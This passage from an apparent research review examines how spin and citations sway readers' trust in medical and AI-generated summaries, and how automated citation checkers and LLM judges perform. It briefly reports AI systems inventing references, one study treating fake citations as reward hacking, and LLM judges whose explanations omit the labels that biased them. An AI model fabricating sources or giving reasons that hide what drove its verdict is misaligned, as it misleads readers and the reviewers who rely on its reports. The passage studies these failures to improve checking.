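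Patients reacted more strongly in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin”* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019), which recruited 900 people, nearly all patients, from an online health community. Each participant read one of 30 news stories about a drug, either as published or rewritten, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the drug was to benefit patients.

| Study in the news story | Original story | Rewritten story | Difference (95% CI) |
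|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trial without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These differences are two to three times the clinicians' 0.71, but part of the gap may come from the rewriting. Boutron and colleagues changed every headline and removed slanted wording from 29 stories, but also added cautions to all 30. For animal and laboratory studies, the standard caution included the fact that fewer than 1% of drugs tested this way are approved for patients. That sentence could lower a reader's rating even if the rest of the story kept its spin. News stories also tend to contain more spin than abstracts and fewer of the numbers that might correct it.

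Readers of the original stories rated drugs tested on animals or cells about as highly as drugs tested in large randomised trials. The stories covered different drugs, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that many patients don't use study design as a cue, although it is one of the better ones.

### The same difference with four descriptions

*Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation* (Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke, 2022) used abstracts of an invented trial of two drugs for back pain, Naranex and Bulofil. In every version, Naranex reduced disability by 1.31 points more than Bulofil on a 24-point scale. This difference was just significant in half of the versions (p = 0.04) and just short of significance in the other half (p = 0.06). Half of the versions in each group also had spin, meaning a favourable title, stronger adjectives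 and an emphasis on subgroups that had done well.

The 297 people who finished the study, 81% of them students in health subjects, rated how much they agreed that Naranex was better, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

| | Without spin | With spin |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.06 | 1 | 6 |
| p = 0.04 | 7 | 7 |

Spin moved the median for the non-significant result almost from one end of the scale to the other. It could not raise the median for the significant result, which was already at the maximum.

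The version without spin also misled people. Its abstract said that the researchers "did not find a statistically significant difference", and readers apparently took this to mean that there was no difference. The median reader flatly disagreed that Naranex was better. That went too far, because the result still leaned towards Naranex, and a p-value of 0.06 is nearly as much evidence as one of 0.04. Readers of all four versions seem to have relied more on the wording than on the numbers, although they were given both.

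### Physicians and overstated conclusions

A Japanese trial with primary care physicians had a more encouraging result. Overstated conclusions raised the physicians' ratings of the treatment by only 0.07 points out of 10, which chance could easily explain. The researchers changed only the conclusion of each abstract, and they added the main result of the study it described wherever the original had failed to report it properly. Reporting the main result clearly may therefore protect readers from an exaggerated conclusion, but it may not be enough when the title and the description of the results are slanted too, as they were for Naranex.

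The physicians were still not good at spotting overstatement. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed the answers of 567 of the physicians, who had rated the validity of a conclusion from 0 to 10. A rating below 5 counted as correct if the conclusion was overstated and wrong if it was sound.

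| Physicians | Low mark for an overstated conclusion | Low mark for a sound conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Had led clinical research | 67% (71 of 106) | 50% (47 of 94) |
| Had not led clinical research | 49% (88 of 180) | 37% or 40% of 187 |

(The last cell has two values because the paper gives the share who marked a sound conclusion correctly as 63%, but its count of 112 out of 187 is 60%.)

Overall, 56% of physicians who read an overstated conclusion gave it a low mark, but so did a little over 40% of those who read a sound one. A low mark therefore raises the odds of overstatement only about 1.3-fold. Physicians who had led research caught more overstatements largely because they marked all conclusions more harshly. Their low marks were hardly better evidence of overstatement than other physicians', though their approval was somewhat better evidence that a conclusion was sound.

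Physicians' odds of marking an overstated conclusion correctly fell by a third for every ten years since graduation. One sentence in the paper's discussion says that physicians with long experience judged better, but the paper's tables contradict it.

Attending a workshop on evidence-based medicine made no visible difference to physicians' performance either (odds ratio 0.93, confidence interval 0.54 to 1.60). This is weak evidence that training fails, because the interval is wide and physicians were not randomly assigned to the workshops. Those who felt unsure of their skills may have been more likely to attend.

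### References that don't support the answer

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports what is probably the largest experiment on references in AI answers. Li and Aral showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine subjects, such as gun control and adult vaccines. Some participants saw answers with clickable references and others saw answers without them. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

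References raised trust in an answer just as much when the links were broken or invented as when they worked. They also made people more willing to share the answer with a friend. The effect on trust was clear for only three of the nine subjects: inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs replaced by AI. It was not clear for vaccines or healthcare, where misplaced trust could do more harm, though there is less data for each subject than for all nine combined.

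References increased trust more among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology. Li and Aral write in their discussion that people with less experience of AI were also more susceptible, but their results show no significant difference by how often people used AI.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each in March 2024. Participants saw answers with zero, one or five citations and rated their trust from 1 to 10. Some citations were relevant web pages, while others came at random from earlier participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Having any citation raised trust slightly, but having five rather than one made no clear difference.

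Ding and colleagues report that random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. But in their regression, answers with random citations scored only 0.13 points above answers with none, which could easily be chance. It is also doubtful that random citations had a smaller effect than relevant ones. Citations appeared as bare numbers, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over the number, which they did for about 10% of cited answers. For the rest, random and relevant citations looked the same. To account for the whole 0.27-point gap between random and relevant citations, participants who checked would have had to rate answers with random citations nearly three points lower. Yet the answers whose random citations they checked had an average trust rating of 7.55, roughly half a point below the average for all cited answers. The gap probably comes mostly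 from other differences between the groups, such as the questions they asked.

The effect of citations in general is also less certain than the published p-values imply, because the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

### How often people check

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 83 of the 197 participants who saw citations looked at the address of at least one. The share was 25% with one citation per answer and 58% with five. Some participants may have moved the mouse over a citation number by accident, which is more likely when there are more of them, so these figures may overstate deliberate checking. Seeing the address without reading the page can reveal that a source is about the wrong subject, but not that a relevant page lacks the fact it is cited for, which is the more common fault in audits of research agents.

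Participants trusted an answer less when they looked at its citations. Ding and colleagues describe this as trust falling when people check, but people may have checked because they already doubted the answer. People who had seen a random address trusted the chatbot's later answers no less than before, but with only 193 checked answers in total, a small loss of trust could have gone unnoticed.

Li and Aral found the opposite pattern for clicks. People with more trust in the AI's answers clicked on them more often and spent less time on them. People click on links out of interest as well as suspicion, so a product's click counts are a poor measure of how carefully its users check its answers.

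### Warnings, approval scores and funding

Uncertainty highlighting colours parts of an answer by how confident the model is in them. In Li and Aral's experiment, it lowered trust even when some of the text was marked green for high confidence, and lowered it more when only low-confidence text was marked, in orange. A useful warning would make people doubt the inaccurate sentences and keep believing the accurate ones. Li and Aral measured trust in the answer as a whole, so we can't tell from their results whether the highlighting did this or made people warier of everything, as leading research seems to have done for the physicians.

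An explanation of how AI search works did not change average trust, but it increased trust among people who had never used generative AI. The text came from Google and described weaknesses as well as strengths, but it also claimed that high-quality web results reduce errors, so it was partly reassuring.

Participants also trusted an answer more if a high percentage of users had supposedly found it helpful, and less if the percentage was low. Li and Aral had generated the percentages at random, so participants were relying on a cue that contained no information about the answer.

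Disclosing funding has had less consistent effects. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 354 French general practitioners abstracts of industry-funded drug trials with favourable conclusions. Naming the company raised confidence in the conclusion by 0.2 points out of 10, and naming it along with the authors' financial ties lowered confidence by 0.4. Neither difference was significant, but the study was large enough to detect only a big effect, and the confidence interval for the second difference allows for a drop of up to 1.3 points. Some earlier experiments found that disclosure makes readers discount a trial, and in one, by Kesselheim and colleagues, readers did so regardless of how good the trial was.

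### Reviewers and specialists

Peer reviewers can also miss errors, even though finding faults is their job. They missed the invented reference in Topaz's own paper, and most invented references in preprints remained after publication. These cases don't show whether the reviewers checked the references and were fooled or never looked. Researchers could test this by planting a known number of errors in a literature review, asking reviewers to list the ones they find, and recording which sources they open.

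Specialists have caught subtler faults when they already knew the correct answer, as with the Spanish plume and the two authors missing from the review on education. Such knowledge is hard to replace with a general checklist. It is also narrow, so specialists may do little better than lay readers outside their own subject.

### Which cues deserve attention

The table lists the cues roughly from most to least useful. "Advice only" means that no experiment in this section varied the cue separately.

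| Cue | What the experiments found | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| The main result, clearly reported | Overstated conclusions did not raise judged benefit when it was present, though spin throughout the abstract still swayed readers | Read it before the conclusion |
| Stated limits | Stories with added cautions and less spin got lower ratings; nobody tested the cautions alone | A good sign if they are specific |
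| Mention of contrary studies | Advice only | A good sign if the text gives their results |
| Disclosed funding | No large effect on confidence in one trial, some discounting in others | A reason to check, not a verdict |
| Named authors | Advice only | Weak, since invented references can carry real names |
| Presence of references | Raises trust even when they are invalid | Worth nothing until someone opens them |
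| Number of references | Five raised trust no more than one | Ignore |
| Other users' approval | Moves trust even when the figures are random | Ignore |
| Fluent writing | Advice only | Ignore, since a language model can write false statements fluently |
| Confident, favourable wording | Raises judged benefit when the results don't justify it | Treat as a reason to look at the numbers |

### Why omission is hardest to see

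Readers of the Naranex abstract could see the p-value, and readers in Li and Aral's experiment could have clicked on any reference they suspected. A summary that leaves out six null trials gives readers nothing comparable to check. None of these experiments removed a study from a review and asked readers whether anything was missing.

Omission can even improve the cues readers use to judge a summary. If a summary leaves out the six null trials of the sleeping pill, the remaining four agree, the writer has less reason to hedge, and every reference supports its sentence. A reader who compared this summary with an honest account of all ten trials might well prefer the four-trial version, because it is clearer and sounds more certain.

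Too much agreement among the cited trials is one possible sign of omission in the text. Even if the pill works, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the effect will miss it one time in five. Fifteen such trials would all succeed only about 3.5% of the time (0.8¹⁵), so a review that cites fifteen favourable trials and no null ones should make a reader suspicious. Four such trials would all succeed 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so a reader who knew only the four-trial summary would have no statistical reason to suspect that six more trials existed.

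## Tests of automated checkers

Software can open every reference in a review, including the ones readers never click on. Some tools only confirm that the cited work exists, while others also check whether its text supports the claim.

### One claim through the pipeline

Most tools of the second kind look up the reference, split the text into individual claims, fetch the source, find the relevant passage, and then judge whether that passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or doesn't address it.

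Suppose a summary of the sleeping pill trials contains the sentence "in adults of all ages, the pill added 20 minutes of sleep a night and halved night-time waking", citing trial B, which enrolled only women over 65. The checker finds the trial's title in a database, so the reference passes. It then splits the sentence into "the pill added 20 minutes of sleep a night" and "the pill halved night-time waking". This drops "in adults of all ages", which applies to both claims and is the only error in the sentence. The checker downloads the trial report, finds both results, and marks both claims as supported.

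Losing a qualifier can also make an accurate sentence look wrong. If the summary had correctly included "in women over 65", the split claims would be broader than the original, and a strict judge might flag them.

*RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool for peer reviewers that tries to avoid such mistakes. The tool checks each claim together with the neighbouring sentences that rely on the same source. It also records cautious wording such as "may indicate", so that the judge doesn't hold a hedged claim to the standard of a firm one.

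### Checking that the reference exists

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems, including its own, on the first step. Its own system extracts a reference's details and looks for them among references it has already verified. If it finds no match, it searches the web and then scholarly databases, and a language model compares the results with the reference.

The first of two test sets mixes 3,586 correct references with 2,500 fakes, which were made by altering real references, for example by changing a word in the title or adding an author. The second contains 467 faulty and 2,889 correct references from real manuscripts and scholarly records. "Fake" here includes a reference to a real paper with the wrong authors or journal, so the term is broader than "fabricated reference".

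| System | Fakes caught (altered set) | Correct references flagged (altered set) | Fakes caught (real-world set) | Correct references flagged (real-world set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |

GPTZero caught 72% of the fakes in both sets, so Shi and colleagues argue that the altered references are a good substitute for real errors. But GPTZero also flagged 17% of the correct references in one set and 47% in the other, and GPT-5.2's rate rose from zero to nearly half. A test on altered references is therefore a poor guide to how many honest authors a tool would wrongly flag. CiteAudit did well on both sets, but its developers also built the benchmark, so the result needs an independent test.

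Falsely accusing authors of fabricating references can have serious consequences for them. ICLR, the machine learning conference, rejected at least 647 submissions for 2026 over fabricated references, according to *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026). arXiv threatens a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output, including invented sources, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

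Even a false alarm rate of 5% is high when invented references are rare. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central are invented, or 27 in every 10,000. At its real-world scores, CiteAudit would catch about 26 of these and wrongly flag about 514 correct references. Only about one flag in 21 would be for an invented reference, so a flag is a reason to search for the reference by hand.

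A checker may also flag a real citation because its databases don't cover the work. Partly for this reason, automated lookups in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) agreed with blind human labels on just 46% of a sample. The researchers therefore had a language model with web search re-examine all 31,980 citations that the lookups had not confirmed. *HALLMARK* (2026) describes a similar problem with DOIs. A publisher's website may block an automated visitor even when the DOI is real, so the tool counts only a rejection by doi.org itself as evidence that a DOI is invented.

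Simply asking a chatbot whether references are real can be less accurate than guessing. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and let them search online. The models averaged 38% accuracy, and the best scored 56% by rejecting almost everything, including 88% of the valid references.

### Getting the source and finding the passage

An automated checker needs the text of a source to check claims against it. Mocan and colleagues' tool obtained the full text of 571 of 992 references (57.6%) from papers in four fields. It obtained 86% in computer science but only 35% in biomedicine. Of the 421 missing texts, 231 had no free copy anywhere, 77 lacked an identifier, and 113 were free but the tool failed to find them. About 7% of the files it downloaded were not the cited work.

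The tool obtained the texts of 90% of the references from 2020 to 2022 but 45% of those from before 2015, so the older sources in a medical review are the least likely to be checked. A report that "no errors were found" should state how many sources the checker could open.

Longer texts also make it harder for checkers to find the right evidence. When Mocan and colleagues gave the tool only abstracts, the right evidence was among its top three passages for 98% of claims. With full papers, the share fell to 68%. Confirming that a quoted passage comes from the paper is hard too, according to *ResearchQA* (2026), because exact matching fails when software garbles the text of a PDF, and matching by similarity accepts invented quotations on the right topic.

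Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that when checkers read only the start of a long source, the share of unsupported claims looks several times higher. Onweller and colleagues' fact check may have done this, which could explain some of the low scores they reported for research agents.

Mocan and colleagues tested how well their tool found sentences, but did not report separate results for numbers that appear only in tables. Trial reports often put their main findings in tables, so a reviewer should check those numbers by hand.

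Finding the wrong passage then leads to wrong verdicts. Mocan and colleagues tested this on 100 hand-labelled citations from *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra judged 73% correctly when given the right passages and 64% when given the ones the tool had found. Both figures count partial support as support. On a larger test with the right passages, counting partial support as a failure cut accuracy from 72% to 32%, mainly because the tool's categories didn't match the annotators'.

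In a trial of the whole pipeline on eight manuscripts, the tool's verdict matched a person's for 71% of claims. In most of the disagreements, the tool rated the claim "partially supported" and the person rated it "supported". The median run took 11 minutes per manuscript.

### What a checker saves a reviewer

Suppose a review makes 200 claims with citations and 34 of them (17%) are wrong, about the rate Baethge and Jergas found in medical articles. A checker that catches 85% of the wrong claims and clears 90% of the 166 correct ones would flag, on average, 28.9 wrong claims (34 × 0.85) and 16.6 correct ones (166 × 0.10). About 64% of its 45.5 flags would be right, and it would miss about five errors.

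An annotation task in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* took ten minutes on average. At that rate, checking all 200 claims by hand would take 33 hours, while checking only the flagged claims would take about seven and a half but leave an error rate of about 3% among the 155 unchecked claims. That is a worthwhile trade-off for most reviews, provided the reviewer also opens the sources for the few claims on which the conclusion depends.

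Real checkers may not perform this well. Goo and colleagues measured five of them on 208 scientific claims that people had labelled. The table applies the results for three of these checkers to the same 200 claims.

| Checker | Errors caught | Sound claims cleared | Claims flagged | Flags that are right | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 85% | 90% | 45 | 64% | 5 |
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 90% | 35 | 53% | 16 |
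| GPT-4o | 92% | 46% | 121 | 26% | 3 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 25% | 157 | 21% | 1 |

The claims flagged by DeBERTa-NLI, a small model trained to tell whether one sentence follows from another, are barely more likely to contain errors than claims picked at random, 17% of which contain errors. Its result in the first column is therefore less impressive than it looks. GPT-4o would save the reviewer only about 13 of the 33 hours. These are older models, and newer ones may do better.

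The checkers differed mostly in how strict they were. When Goo and colleagues adjusted three of them to catch the same share of errors, all three checkers separated sound claims from wrong ones about equally well. A user can therefore choose whether to miss more errors or check more false alarms, but may gain little by switching to a more expensive model.

A checker's strictness also affects published error rates. Given the same answers from AI research tools, different checkers marked from about 3% to about 18% of citations as unsupported. Much of the difference came from strict checkers rejecting good citations. Comparing audits that used different checkers therefore can't show which of two tools is more faithful, even if both audits were careful.

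Checkers also disagree on which citations are bad. Goo and colleagues ran three checkers on 300 sentences with citations, and 60–80% of the citations that one checker flagged were accepted by another.

They propose using human-labelled examples to set the threshold so that the checker catches a chosen share of errors. This worked when the new errors resembled the labelled ones. A threshold set to catch 90% of easy errors, where the passage didn't address the question, caught only 37% of harder ones, where the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim. In the 200-claim review, that would mean missing 21 errors instead of three. Most misreported sources in real reviews are probably the harder kind, because writers usually cite something on the right topic.

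### Doctors and judges

SourceCheckup, developed at Stanford, applies the later steps of the pipeline to medical answers. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, an early version tested five leading models on 1,200 questions like those people ask on medical forums. It split the answers into statements and compared more than 40,000 pairs of statements and cited sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that answers with valid links weren't always fully supported, even when the model had retrieved documents before writing.

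An answer is fully supported only if every statement in it is supported, so this measure is much stricter than the share of supported statements. If each statement has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with ten statements has only about a 60% chance of being fully supported (0.95¹⁰).

The model used as a judge in SourceCheckup agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model was better than a doctor, because a consensus removes some individual mistakes. Suppose the model and the doctors are each right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two doctors will agree on about 75% of yes-or-no questions, but the model will agree with the majority of three doctors on about 81%, even though it is no more accurate than any of them.

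Some tests of judges are even easier to pass. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports that all five annotators endorsed an LLM judge's score on 225 of 254 criteria for research reports. But the annotators could see the score and the judge's reasoning, and only had to mark them as reasonable or unreasonable. People will often accept a score they wouldn't have given themselves if the explanation is plausible. *DeepSurvey* (2026) uses the low variation in a judge's scores between runs as part of the evidence that the judge is reliable, but a judge that made the same mistake every time would also score consistently.

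### Judges that share mistakes

A second judge is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 decide whether sources supported 160 statements from AI-generated answers. The two models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but only moderately with people (about 0.47). Some of the human labels may be wrong, but the result suggests that models from different companies can make the same errors. If one of these models wrote a review and the other checked it, their agreement would be weak evidence that the claims were sound.

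The judges' accuracy, measured against the human labels, also depended on the material. It was about 90% on short factual claims and about 60% on a set of harder questions for experts. A checker's score on one dataset may therefore not apply to another, so a reviewer who wants to know how well a checker works should label a sample from the review in question by hand.

The wording of the request can also change the verdict. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, put the same questions to 14 LLM judges in two opposite forms. In one task, the judges decided whether an answer was truthful, and later whether it was *not* truthful, so a consistent judge would answer yes to one question and no to the other. GPT-5 gave contradictory verdicts on 5.6% of the 1,000 answers, Llama 3.3 70B on 15.5%, and Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, on 84.7%.

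OpenAI's models tended to answer no to both forms of the question, and the Llama models tended to answer yes. A Llama model would therefore miss errors if asked whether a source supports a claim, and raise false alarms if asked whether the source *fails* to support it. Hwang and colleagues tested truthfulness, toxicity, grammar and harmful instructions, but not citations. If GPT-5's rate held for citations, it would contradict itself on about 11 claims in a 200-claim review. Asking both questions about every claim would double the number of questions, but it would identify those contradictions for a person to settle.

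A judge's explanation may omit what influenced its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges favoured responses labelled as recent or as written by an expert, but almost never mentioned the labels in their reasons. A checker could guard against this bias by hiding the source's authors and date from the judge, unless the claim is about them.

### Finding what a review leaves out

All these checkers start from the references in the text, so they can't detect omissions. Mocan and colleagues deliberately limit their tool to the works that a manuscript cites, and Goo and colleagues leave selective citation to future work.

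An agent can look for omissions by searching the literature without seeing the review, then comparing its list of studies with the review's. The comparison is easy to automate, but the search may have low recall. It can still be useful, because it takes fewer studies to reveal an omission than to measure its extent. Without a library login, the best tool in Al Kalbani and colleagues' search found 41% of the articles. If an agent had the same 41% chance of finding each of the six null trials, independently, it would find at least one about 96% of the time (1 − 0.59⁶). Even with the 7% recall of the worst tool, the chance would be 35%. But if all six trials are on a website that blocks the agent, it will find none.

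Al Kalbani and colleagues measured how many articles the tools found, not how often a new search would reveal that a review was slanted. One missing null trial is also weak evidence of slant, since the review may have omitted just as many favourable trials.

A second approach is to list the findings that a good review should contain and have a judge look for each one. The nearest measurement comes from another field. *TimeSage-EV* (2026) tests AI systems that analyse data over time. An LLM judge and a person agreed 94.5% of the time on whether an answer covered the listed points fully, partly or not at all, but only 76% of the time on quality. A judge may therefore be good at finding listed points, but the result doesn't show whether the list was complete.

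The items on the list also need to be specific. A clause about "some inconsistent early findings" will satisfy an item like "mentions trials with null results". An item such as "six of the ten trials found no clear benefit" is harder to satisfy without giving readers the main fact. Someone who knows the literature has to write the list, preferably before reading the review.

The third approach is to give the review to a second AI system and ask it for contrary studies that the review omits. The closest measured result comes from older chatbots, which did poorly. Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, asked chatbots for the studies in 11 published reviews. GPT-4 found 15 of the 109 studies, and 34 of the 119 references it gave were invented. A current agent that searches the web should do much better,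 but this experiment doesn't measure how much better.

Asking for contrary studies is also a leading question. The system may comply by offering trials of a different drug or describing a mildly positive result as a failure. The reviewer can ask for missing *favourable* studies in a separate run, and check both sets of suggestions like any other citation. A suggested null trial counts against the review only after somebody has confirmed that the trial exists, tested the same pill, and had a null result.
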